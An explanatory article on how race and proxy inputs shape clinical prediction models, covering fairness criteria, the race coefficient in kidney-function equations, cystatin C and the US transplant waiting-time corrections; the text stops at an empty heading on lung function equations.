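# When predictive accuracy hides objectionable reasoning in clinical AI

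## Accuracy, proxies and race in clinical prediction

A clinical prediction model is an equation or computer program that uses what a doctor knows about a patient today to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease or will later come to harm. Doctors use these estimates to decide who gets a further test, a drug, an operation or a place on a transplant list. Many of the equations used in American medicine have included the patient's race as an input. Others leave race out but rely on something correlated with it, or on data that reflect how hospitals treated earlier patients. Developers include such inputs because they often make predictions more accurate, but critics object to the source of that accuracy.

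The dispute is therefore about a model's reasoning route, meaning the inputs and associations it uses to make a prediction, whether or not they appear in its output. Two models can be equally accurate while using quite different routes, and the usual performance measures do not show the difference.

### From patient records to a decision

Prediction models are numerous. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, cite reviews that counted 263 in obstetrics alone and 606 related to covid-19. To build one, researchers start from the records of patients whose outcome they already know. They choose the predictors (age, blood pressure, a laboratory value), and a computer searches for the weights that bring the equation's output as close as possible to what happened to those patients. For a yes-or-no outcome a common form is logistic regression:

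log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's risk, each x is a predictor, and each b is a coefficient, the weight found by the search. A coefficient of 0.7 on a yes-or-no predictor roughly doubles the odds of the outcome. A race coefficient changes an equation's result when the patient's record gives a particular race. For years, one such coefficient raised Black patients' estimated kidney function. Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with something more flexible and may take hundreds of inputs, but like the weighted sum, they come from a search for whatever fits the past records, regardless of why a predictor works.

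In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) study UTICalc, a small equation of this sort that estimates the chance of a urinary tract infection in a feverish child aged 2 to 23 months. Children that young cannot give a urine sample on request, and the quick way to get one is with a catheter, which is unpleasant. The first version, from 2018, had five yes-or-no inputs: whether the child was under 12 months, was a circumcised boy, was Black, had a fever above 39°C, and had some other source of fever. If the estimate was 2% or more, the calculator recommended the catheter.

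That 2% is a decision threshold, the score at which a prediction triggers an action. A threshold this low catches about 95% of infected children, but it also leads to many needless catheters because about 65% of uninfected children score above it. Because the race coefficient lowered the estimate for Black children, a Black child could fall below 2% when a non-Black child with the same symptoms did not.

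### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a patient with the outcome scores higher than a patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed ones. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients it puts at 10% risk will have the outcome. Halving all of that model's predictions would make them too low, but the AUC would stay the same because the ranking wouldn't change.

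Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give an example from a validation study of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Two models of 10-year cardiovascular risk had almost the same AUC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. Anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham, the worse model. A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within groups, if the errors in two groups cancel out. Much of the case for including race in equations rests on that possibility.

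A proxy feature is an input that predicts an outcome because it is correlated with an unmeasured cause. For example, race might predict lung disease because it is correlated with exposure to polluted air. Better data on causes can make a proxy feature unnecessary. A proxy target is an outcome that developers train a model to predict in place of the one that matters, usually because it is easier to find in the records. The cost of a patient's care is a proxy target when the purpose is to find the sickest patients. A model with a proxy target may be perfectly calibrated and still predict the wrong outcome.

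### Two groups and a hidden exposure

An invented example shows how group membership can predict disease by acting as a proxy for a harmful exposure. Suppose the exposure affects 40% of the 1,000 patients in group A and 20% of the 1,000 patients in group B. In both groups, patients with the exposure have a 20% risk of the disease and everyone else has a 5% risk. The expected number of cases is then 400 × 0.20 + 600 × 0.05 = 110 in group A (11%) and 200 × 0.20 + 800 × 0.05 = 80 in group B (8%).

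A model given only the group predicts 11% for everyone in A and 8% for everyone in B. It is calibrated in both groups, but its prediction is wrong for every individual, because each person's risk is either 20% or 5%. A model given neither the group nor the exposure predicts 9.5% for everyone, which is too low for A and too high for B. A model given the exposure correctly predicts 20% or 5% for each person, and adding the group does not change its predictions.

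| Model's input | Predicted risk | AUC | Patients treated at a 10% threshold | Cases among them (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.5% for all | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Group only | 11% in A, 8% in B | 0.54 | 1,000 | 110 |
| Exposure | 20% or 5% | 0.68 | 600 | 120 |

Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. With the group model, they treat everyone in A and no one in B, so 600 people in A are treated although their risk is only 5%, and 200 people in B go untreated although their risk is 20%. A 10% threshold implies that treating one case is worth treating nine people unnecessarily. After subtracting unnecessary treatments at that rate, the benefit of treating by group is equivalent to about 11 treated cases per 2,000 patients (110 − 890/9), compared with about 67 when treating by exposure (120 − 480/9). These figures give some support to both defenders and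 critics of race-based prediction, since the group label is better than nothing when exposure is unmeasured but a poor substitute for measuring exposure.

Predictions based on the group label can also become inaccurate when exposure changes. If exposure in group A fell to 20%, perhaps because a factory closed, the group model would still predict 11% when the true risk was 8%. The exposure model would need no change. Efthimiou and colleagues write that predictors that do not cause the outcome may still improve a model but may work less well in other settings.

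Diabetes screening offers a real counterpart. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compares a risk model fitted to age, body mass index and race or ethnicity with one that leaves out race and ethnicity. The race-blind model underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. It gave one hypothetical White patient a risk of 1.9%, although 1.3% of such patients have the disease, and the difference changed the advice from not screening to screening. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) also found that including race improved calibration in every group. But when it put a dollar value on the health gains and costs, the benefit of including race was smaller than one might expect, because patients whose advice changes usually have a risk near the threshold, where the benefit and cost of screening are about equal.

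### Three criteria of fairness, and why they conflict

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of whether a model is fair to different groups. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, reduces them to three. Here, R stands for the score, G for the group and Y for the outcome.

- Independence: scores have the same distribution in every group (R ⊥ G, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of").
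- Separation: error rates are equal across groups. Among people who have the outcome, and again among people who do not, the score does not depend on the group (R ⊥ G | Y).
- Sufficiency: the same score means the same outcome risk in every group (Y ⊥ G | R). This is nearly the same thing as calibration within each group.

Sufficiency has the most obvious appeal for medical risk scores, since a doctor who reads "10%" wants it to mean 10% whatever group the patient belongs to. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) recommends it for clinical decision support for much the same reason. Independence fits medicine less well because diseases differ in frequency between groups, and *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) warns that ignoring these differences when allocating care may be inefficient.

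When the outcome is more common in one group, the three criteria cannot in general all hold. Suppose a test achieves separation in the example above by flagging 70% of future cases and 30% of everyone else in both groups. In A it flags 77 of the 110 cases and 267 of the 890 others. In B it flags 56 of the 80 cases and 276 of the 920 others. Flagged people then have a 22% risk in A and a 17% risk in B, so sufficiency fails. Independence fails narrowly, with 344 people flagged in A and 332 in B. Both criteria fail because the same error rates apply to groups with different proportions of future cases. Independence and sufficiency also conflict with each other. If the same score means the same risk in both groups, and both have the same spread of scores, then their overall risk must be the same, but A's is higher.

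Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the best-known version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal outcome rates, and it can come close only if the data are close to one of those cases. The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software. It also explains why both sides were right in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Critics pointed to unequal errors between Black and White defendants, and defenders replied that the score was equally well calibrated for both.

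The exposure model from the example also fails some of the tests, even though it uses the actual cause and is the best model the example allows. It satisfies sufficiency, since a score of 20% means a 20% risk in both groups, but it fails separation and independence. At the 10% threshold, it catches 73% of the cases in A and only 50% in B, and it wrongly flags 36% of the healthy people in A and 17% in B. The group-only model is calibrated in each group, even though it is wrong about everyone. Barocas and colleagues explain that the criteria depend only on the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes, and that quite different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. Neither unequal error rates nor calibration can therefore establish whether a model's reasoning is objectionable.

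In 2022 the developers of UTICalc removed race from the calculator and added two predictors, the duration of the fever and any history of infection. Anderson and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the share of infections caught had become more equal between Black and other children. They then ran both versions through a decision tree that assigned penalties to catheters, antibiotics and missed infections. Average expected utility hardly changed (0.9504 before and 0.9499 after), but many individual recommendations did. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one; of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fair predictions do not always produce fair outcomes. That may well be so, but the gap in utility between the groups did shrink, from 0.015 to 0.007, and a comparison of under 300 children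 may have been too small to confirm the reduction.

### The article that started the present debate

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, *New England Journal of Medicine*, June 2020) gave a partial list of race-adjusted tools. Vyas later traced the idea for the paper to medical school, according to the National Academies' workshop record, *History of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms and Their Impact on Achieving Health Equity* (2023). Her lecturers taught that race was not a reliable proxy for genetic difference, but the calculators used in the clinic adjusted for it.

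The list had 13 tools from heart, kidney and lung medicine, surgery, obstetrics, urology, cancer care and the treatment of bone loss. Most of the adjustments made Black patients look healthier or less at risk than other patients with the same findings, which could delay or prevent tests and treatment. Others raised Black patients' predicted risk, and the worry was that this might steer them away from a useful operation. The evidence behind the adjustments varied. The STONE score for kidney stones, for instance, gave 3 of its 13 points to any patient who was not Black, and a later validation study found that this item did not predict stones.

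Vyas and colleagues granted that it was defensible for developers to look for factors that correlated with the outcome, as race often did. But they thought it was a mistake to adjust for race without working out what it was a proxy for. If racial differences in outcome came from genes, an adjustment might be justified, but they considered this exceedingly unlikely in most cases, because studies find more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. They thought the differences more probably reflect the effects of racism on health. In that case, an adjustment does nothing about the cause, and may add to the harm if it discourages doctors from offering care. The racial categories are also too crude for some patients. For example, guidelines did not say whether to correct the kidney function estimate of a patient with a White mother and a Black father.

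They defended the use of race in describing disparities and did not want physicians to ignore it. They asked anyone building or using an equation to first determine whether robust evidence supports the race adjustment, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether it would relieve health inequities or make them worse.

*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (Manski, 2021) responds directly to the demand for a mechanism, arguing that causal analysis is unnecessary when the aim is to do the best for each patient. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer because it improves prediction, and Manski applies the same reasoning to race. Some patients may dislike the practice but still accept it if the health benefit is large enough. The argument is hard to fault for a single decision about one patient, provided the probabilities are correct and the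 right outcome is being predicted. The 11 cases gained by the group model are an example. But the argument does not settle the question about inequities, which concerns whole groups over time and outcome data that past care may have shaped.

Congress asked a federal agency to review the matter in September 2020. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies' *Reconsidering Race in Clinical Algorithms*, a report on a 2023 meeting, summarises the review's findings. Of 12 studies on how algorithms affect racial disparities, four suggested that algorithms could improve equity, one found no effect, and seven showed that algorithms could perpetuate inequities, whether by including race or by excluding it.

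### Race, ancestry and exposure

The race recorded for a patient is a social classification, which people make by appearance or by saying which group they belong to. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* (2026) points out that people with similar genetic makeup may fall into different racial categories in different societies. The record can also be wrong. A speaker at the National Academies workshop cited research in which physicians misclassified the race of more than half their patients.

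Genetic ancestry is a person's biological descent, which researchers estimate from DNA markers. It varies continuously, so two people who both identify as Black may have very different proportions of African ancestry. Social exposure covers the air a person breathes, their income and housing, the discrimination they meet and the care they get. Race correlates with both ancestry and social exposure, and a race coefficient does not separate the two. According to the Council of Medical Specialty Societies, race has stood in for skin colour, muscle mass, genetics, poverty and accumulated experience of racism.

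Studies can sometimes separate the effects of genetic ancestry from those of social conditions. Egede, Campbell and Walker (2025), in *Genetic Ancestry, Structural Racism, Social Determinants of Health, and Mortality*, discuss an analysis of 9,685 Black adults in a Los Angeles cohort. The researchers estimated each person's percentage of African ancestry from 21,431 genetic variants, and measured racial and income segregation and socioeconomic conditions in each person's neighbourhood. Compared with these structural factors, ancestry added little to the explanation of who died. But the outcome was death from any cause, so the result does not rule out a genetic effect on a particular test. For example, many Black patients have a genetic profile that doctors need to allow for when they interpret a low count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies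 describes how algorithms that did not allow for this profile sent such patients for extensive and costly investigations. The relevant fact in this case is still the genetic profile, for which race is only a proxy.

Removing race from a model's inputs does not fully solve the problem, partly because a model can often infer race from enough other inputs, as some X-ray models do. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that simply discarding race can sometimes do greater harm, and advises including it only where it makes a model fairer and its role is clear.

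Developers still disagree about whether to use race as a predictor. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) keeps Black race in its model. In its cohort, 35.9% of Black patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, compared with 20.7% of White patients. It estimates that without race the model would understate an average Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) suggests that in emergency departments, race may be more useful for checking a model's fairness than for making its predictions.

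In all such cases, it remains unclear how an evaluator should judge a model whose accuracy depends on a feature like race, when neither accuracy nor any of the fairness criteria shows how the model reaches its predictions. It is also unclear who should decide which features are acceptable: the developers who fit the model, the medical societies that endorse it, regulators and courts, or the patients whose care it changes.

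## The kidney function equation

Vyas and colleagues included the equation for kidney function in their 2020 list. American kidney societies have since recommended dropping its race coefficient, and the transplant system has also tried to restore the waiting time that patients lost because of it. The case is easier to check than most because kidney function has a true value on the day of the test, which researchers can measure, whereas a risk score predicts an event that either happens or doesn't. Researchers can therefore tell how much each version of the equation over- or underestimates kidney function, and for which patients.

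### Creatinine and the origin of the coefficient

The kidneys clean the blood by passing it through microscopic filters. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume they filter per minute, scaled to a standard body size and expressed in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. A rate of 90 or more is normal, and one that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. Staff measure GFR by injecting a substance that the kidneys remove, such as iohexol, and taking blood samples over several hours to see how fast it disappears.

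That is too slow and costly for routine care, so laboratories estimate the rate from a single blood sample and report it as the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. The usual marker is creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Healthy kidneys filter it out, so its level in the blood rises as filtration falls. But the level also depends on how much creatinine the body makes. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (Lamb, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) lists muscle mass, diet and inherited differences in production among the influences that the equations cannot account for. A bodybuilder and a frail old woman with the same creatinine level are likely to have very different kidney function. The equations include age and sex as a rough correction, and for two decades they also included race.

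The race coefficient appeared in 1999, in an equation from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, quote the reason the equation's developers gave: "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". More muscle would mean more creatinine at the same level of kidney function, so an equation without race would underestimate Black patients' kidney function. The MDRD equation eventually raised Black patients' estimates by 21%. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a more accurate replacement, which raised them by 16%.

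The claim about muscle has less support than the finding it was meant to explain. To build the 2009 equation, CKD-EPI pooled 10 studies that had measured filtration directly in 8,254 people, 2,601 of them Black. A regression on the logarithms of the values gave each input a multiplier, which was 1.159 for Black race. This means that at the same age, sex and creatinine level, Black participants' measured filtration was on average about 16% higher than other participants'. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the adjustment to studies with small numbers of Black patients and a false theory about creatinine, which describes the 1999 equation better than the 2009 one.

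The later data had a different weakness, because none of the 10 studies had a representative sample and the Black participants differed from the others in more than race. Their average filtration rate was 56, compared with 73 for everyone else. They were heavier, and fewer of them had diabetes (11%, compared with 37% of the others) or were healthy people offering to donate a kidney (3%, compared with 17%). A regression that includes only age, sex, creatinine and race may attribute some of these differences to race. The race coefficient may also not apply in other countries. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study of 100 Brazilian patients that concluded the equations needed no adjustment for race in Brazil.

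Hsu, Yang and colleagues roughly tested the muscle explanation in 2021, in a cohort of 1,248 Americans with chronic kidney disease, 458 of whom were Black. Creatinine equations without race systematically misjudged filtration, even after the researchers adjusted for many other influences on creatinine. If extra muscle fully explained the error, these adjustments should have removed most of it. Defenders of the race coefficient can fairly reply that it captured something real but unmeasured, though critics can answer that nobody had identified it after 20 years. The coefficient had decent evidence of a correlation, at least among Americans, but it lacked an established mechanism, which Vyas and colleagues had also asked for.

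### Two formulas and one patient

QxMD, a site of medical calculators, gives the 2009 equation as follows, where S is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre:

eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

In 2021 CKD-EPI fitted the same kind of equation to the same 8,254 people without telling the regression anyone's race:

eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

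In both equations, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, roughly where creatinine stops being normal. The exponent α applies only below that point. It is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men in the 2009 equation, and −0.241 and −0.302 in the 2021 equation. For anyone with serious kidney disease, the "min" term equals 1, so creatinine affects the estimate only through the "max" term.

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5, the 2009 equation divides 3.5 by 0.9 to get 3.89, then raises that to the power −1.209 to get 0.194. Multiplying by 141 gives 27.3, and multiplying by the age term (0.993 to the power 55, or 0.68) gives 18.5. If his record lists him as Black, the equation also multiplies by 1.159, which gives 21.5. The 2021 equation gives 19.8 regardless of his recorded race.

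These small differences matter because American patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once their filtration falls to 20. Solving each equation for the creatinine level at which a man of 55 reaches that threshold shows what the coefficient did:

| Equation | His eGFR at creatinine 3.5 | Creatinine at which he reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, not recorded as Black | 18.5 | 3.3 |
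| 2009, recorded as Black | 21.5 | 3.7 |
| 2021 | 19.8 | 3.5 |

Under the 2009 equation, a Black man's creatinine had to reach a level about 13% higher than a non-Black man's before his waiting time began. The delay depended on how fast his kidneys were failing. A patient whose estimate was 20 without the race coefficient had one of 23.2 with it. If his estimate fell by 2 a year, he would qualify about a year and a half later. A patient with one Black and one White parent could gain or lose that time depending on which race a clerk recorded.

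The table also shows a less familiar consequence of the 2021 equation. Its results fall between the two old ones, so Black patients reach the threshold sooner and everyone else reaches it a little later. This happens because a single regression fitted to two groups that differ gives results between the two groups' values, closer to those of whichever group supplied more of the data.

### Accuracy with and without the coefficient

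Researchers judge these equations by bias and P30. Bias is the typical gap between the estimate and the measured value, and its sign shows whether the equation tends to overestimate or underestimate. P30 is the share of estimates that fall within 30% of the measured value. American kidney specialists aim for a P30 of at least 90%. This target is lenient, because if a patient's measured filtration rate is 20, any estimate from 14 to 26 counts as a success.

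CKD-EPI tested the old and new equations on 4,050 people from 12 other studies, 579 of them Black. It also tested the 2009 equation without the multiplier, a shortcut that some hospitals had already adopted.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | P30, Black participants | Median error, others | P30, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 85.1% | 0.5 too high | 89.5% |
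| 2009 creatinine, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 86.4% | 0.5 too high | 89.5% |
| 2021 creatinine, race-free | 3.6 too low | 87.2% | 3.9 too high | 86.5% |
| 2012 cystatin C, race-free | 0.1 too high | 84.6% | 0.7 too low | 88.9% |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, race-free | 0.1 too low | 90.5% | 2.9 too high | 90.8% |

In these data, the critics were right that the race coefficient made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. The median overestimate was 3.7. But leaving the coefficient out made their kidneys look sicker than they were, by nearly twice as much. A coefficient somewhat smaller than 1.159 would have fitted these patients better than either 1.159 or no coefficient.

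The 2021 creatinine equation is less accurate than its predecessor mainly for patients who are not Black. Their median error grew from 0.5 to 3.9, and their P30 fell by 3 percentage points. For Black patients the results are mixed. The error is about as large as before but in the opposite direction, and P30 rose by 2 points, while the share placed in the correct stage of disease fell from 63.2% to 61.8%. The gap between the groups gives defenders of the race coefficient a stronger argument. Relative to measured values, Black participants' estimates were 3.2 higher than other participants' with race in the equation and are 7.6 lower without it. Removing race therefore widened the typical difference between the estimates for a Black patient and a non-Black patient with the same true filtration, which is the opposite of what many people would expect.

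CKD-EPI checked whether a different mix of participants would have closed that gap. Changing the proportion of Black people in the development data from 0% to 100% shifted the error from one group to the other, but the difference between the groups stayed the same. When CKD-EPI adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured filtration, the 2009 equation was unbiased for Black participants and underestimated filtration for everyone else, and the gap was again unchanged. So the claim that the old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function depends partly on which laboratory method is taken as correct, but the claim that creatinine relates to filtration differently in the two groups of American participants doesn't depend on that choice.

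Yan and colleagues pooled 12 studies with 44,721 participants. Six of the studies compared Black patients with others. Across all the creatinine equations, estimates were too low by an average of 2.1 in Black participants, with a P30 of 82.6%, and by 1.3 in others, with a P30 of 87.2%. These averages are hard to interpret because they mix equations that include race with equations that omit it, and because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Individual results for Black participants ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low. This range depends partly on who was in the study. For example, the 2021 creatinine equation had a P30 of 91.9% among Black people being assessed as kidney donors and 68.7% among Black outpatients at the Mayo Clinic.

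The review observes, more usefully, that the ordinary error in creatinine equations is at least as large as anything the race term adds or removes. That is true for a single patient, and it is a good reason for a doctor not to treat 19.8 and 21.5 as different findings. It is a weaker reason to think the coefficient did not matter. Ordinary errors put some patients on the waiting list too early and others too late, but a multiplier moves every group member's estimate in the same direction, so a rule with a strict cutoff at 20 delays listing for the whole group.

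Lamb and colleagues measured filtration in 1,167 adults with moderate kidney disease at six centres in England. The 2009 creatinine equation came within 30% of the measured value (P30) for 90.2% of participants, and the 2021 version did so for 88.0%. The 2021 equation, though designed to be fairer, was less accurate for Black than for White participants. Leaving the race multiplier out of the 2009 equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy for Black participants. Only 60 participants were Black, and the researchers call their evidence on this point provisional.

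European practice differs from American. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of that marker in patients with diabetes, reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for Black people. England's guideline body also dropped the adjustment in 2021. Keeping the 2009 equation without the adjustment leaves estimates for the White majority as accurate as they were, but if the American figures hold in Europe, it gives Black patients the version whose estimates were 7.1 too low.

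Every version of the creatinine equation that omits race makes errors in at least one of the two groups, so choosing a version partly means deciding who should bear the error, and which kind. An estimate that is too high can delay diagnosis, referral and transplant listing, and can lead doctors to prescribe drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys. An estimate that is too low leads to earlier treatment but also to false diagnoses, and it can rule out useful drugs. Black Americans are over three times as likely as White Americans to suffer kidney failure and less likely to get a transplant, so many people would prefer an error that brings care forward to one that delays it. That view is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about harms and can't be settled by comparing accuracy.

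### Cystatin C

The last two rows of the table show that using cystatin C avoids most of this problem. Cystatin C is a small protein that the kidneys also filter from the blood. Muscle and diet affect it less than they affect creatinine, and its level at a given filtration rate seems to differ little between Black and other patients. CKD-EPI's 2012 cystatin C equation never included race, and its median error was below 1 in both groups. Hsu and colleagues similarly found that, in their cohort, they could use cystatin C to estimate filtration without race about as well as the race-based creatinine equations did.

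Using both markers together is better still, because most of the factors that distort creatinine do not distort cystatin C. The race-free equation with both markers had a P30 above 90% in each group. The gap between the groups was 3.0, about the same as the 3.2 that the old creatinine equation achieved by using race. In the English cohort, the combined equations reached a P30 of 94.9%, and Lamb and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy differed between ethnic groups.

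This is a real version of the hypothetical exposure in the earlier example, where a group label helped only until someone measured the cause. Researchers still can't explain why creatinine behaves differently in Black Americans, but they don't need to if they can measure a second substance that doesn't differ in this way.

Cystatin C testing faces practical obstacles. A test costs about £3.80 in England, compared with £0.43 for creatinine, and one English district runs 1.3 creatinine tests per inhabitant each year. England's guideline body does not yet recommend cystatin C, although American guidelines support it, particularly as a check on a creatinine result. The marker is also subject to error, because steroid treatment and smoking alter it and laboratories do not all measure it the same way. The manufacturer's test that Lamb and colleagues first used gave readings about 12% too high.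 The cystatin C equation had a P30 of 72.5% with those readings, and 89.5% after they recalibrated the results against another manufacturer's test. A calibration error of that size can distort estimates by nearly as much as the race coefficient did, although it affects everyone.

### How many decisions changed

CKD-EPI's projections suggest that replacing the coefficient had a more modest effect on the care of kidney patients than the debate over it might imply. CKD-EPI applied the equations to 4,563 adults from a national health survey and scaled the results up to the American population of 2019. Out of every 1,000 Black adults, the 2021 creatinine equation put 20 more below an eGFR of 60 than the 2009 equation had, 4 more below 45 and 1 more below 30. Among other adults, it put 16 fewer per 1,000 below 60, 4 fewer below 45 and 1 fewer below 30.

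Most of the people whose category changed therefore gained or lost a diagnosis of early disease. About 620,000 more Black adults would meet the definition of chronic kidney disease, and 3.1 million fewer adults of other races would. Far fewer people crossed the lower thresholds, where doctors consider specialist referral, dialysis and transplants. The projections count changes in estimated kidney function, and doctors do not always act on an estimate. Obayemi and colleagues note that referral patterns vary widely and that patients face many other barriers to a prompt referral, so even fewer people probably had their treatment changed.

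A small share of the population can still be a large number of patients, and the coefficient mattered greatly for those close to the transplant threshold because the wait for a kidney averages three to five years. The transplant list is also the only place where the United States tried to undo the coefficient's past effects as well as prevent future ones, and the results are the best available evidence of the harm it had done.

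### Giving back waiting time

In 2021 a joint task force of the two main kidney organisations recommended the race-free equation. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, then prohibited transplant programmes from using any estimate that included race, starting on 27 July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this rule did not help Black patients who were already on the waiting list and might have joined it late because of the old equation. In December 2022 the OPTN's board unanimously approved a remedy. It took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

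The policy gave every kidney programme a year to write to all its candidates, go through its whole waiting list and apply for a correction for each person who qualified (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). According to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a Black candidate qualifies if an old blood result gave an eGFR above 20 with the race coefficient and 20 or below without it. Waiting time then runs from the date of that result. The man of 55 in the example would qualify, since his estimates were 21.5 and 18.5. Only candidates listed in the system as Black or African American are eligible, so the policy has to rely on race to undo the effects of its earlier use. Some commenters on the rules worried about candidates of mixed background, and the committee in charge agreed that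 programmes should take care not to exclude them.

The old result was often hard to find. Obayemi and colleagues studied Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, where 274 Black candidates were eligible for review. Of these, 109 received a correction to their waiting time, and the centre could not find a qualifying laboratory result for another 104. The remaining 61 had already had a transplant, left the list or died. The 109 gained 298 years of waiting time in total, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7, and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024. Other single centres have corrected the waiting times of 26% to 54% of the candidates they reviewed.

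Some of the 104 may never have had the blood test. Many patients first learn that they have kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis, and nobody could have recorded their decline. Others probably had the test at an emergency department, a family doctor's surgery or a commercial laboratory whose records the transplant centre cannot open. Patients with well-documented care could therefore get the remedy more easily than those without it, though the coefficient may well have delayed both groups. In 2025 the network's Minority Affairs Committee proposed that each programme write down which sources it searches and tell candidates the outcome. It decided against a standard list of sources, reasoning that programmes differ too much in size and record systems.

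### Transplants after the corrections

A national study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, led by Rohan Khazanchi of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Boston Medical Center, examined whether the corrections led to transplants. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports the figures. The study covered 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, 56,344 of them Black, and ran from January 2022 to June 2025. Of these candidates, 21,119 received corrections, gaining a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total.

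The researchers used an interrupted time series, fitting one trend to transplant rates before the policy and another to rates afterwards, then checking for a jump when the policy began. They found an immediate rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0) for Black candidates and no significant change for everyone else. Because the policy was not randomly assigned, something else that happened at the start of 2023 could have caused the rise, but it would have had to affect Black candidates and not the others. The type of transplant is also consistent with the policy being the cause. The rise was in transplants from deceased donors, whose kidneys the system allocates partly by waiting time. The rate of transplants from living donors, who usually choose their recipient, did not change significantly.

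In a commentary quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University takes the study's findings to suggest that the improvement for Black patients did not harm anyone else. That may be right, since the overall transplant rate grew over the period, but the evidence does not rule out harm. The interval for other candidates runs from a fall of 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings to a rise of 0.7. These candidates outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, so a fall of 1.8 would offset about three-quarters of the gain. When kidneys are scarce, moving one person up the list moves someone else down. The better defence of the policy is that the people it moved up should already have been higher on the list.

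After the jump, the rate for Black candidates declined by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month. Over the 30 months to June 2025, that adds up to a loss of about 3 per 1,000 listings, more than half of the initial gain. But the rate for other candidates declined at the same pace, so the cause was not specific to the corrections, and Black candidates kept their gain relative to other candidates. By the end of the study, 7,484 of the candidates with corrections, a little over a third, had received a kidney.

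Khazanchi told the Inquirer that it was surprising that fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. HCPLive's figures give 37%, so the two reports probably count candidates differently. A separate analysis described by CU Anschutz found that programmes had corrected 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year. Khazanchi offered two possible reasons for the low number: some patients' disease went undetected until their kidneys failed, and centres had uneven resources for searching old records. If centres missed eligible patients, a better search would still help them. But if most of the uncorrected candidates never had a blood result between the two thresholds, then the coefficient did not keep them waiting, or at least no record can show that it did.

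In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, describes the levelling-off as natural now that the system has made up for past delays. Few old delays remained once programmes had corrected the existing list, and new candidates whose doctors used the race-free equation throughout have none. The corrections did not help people who never reached the list for lack of money, insurance or a timely referral. White candidates had the highest transplant rate both before and after the policy.

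## Lung function reference equations

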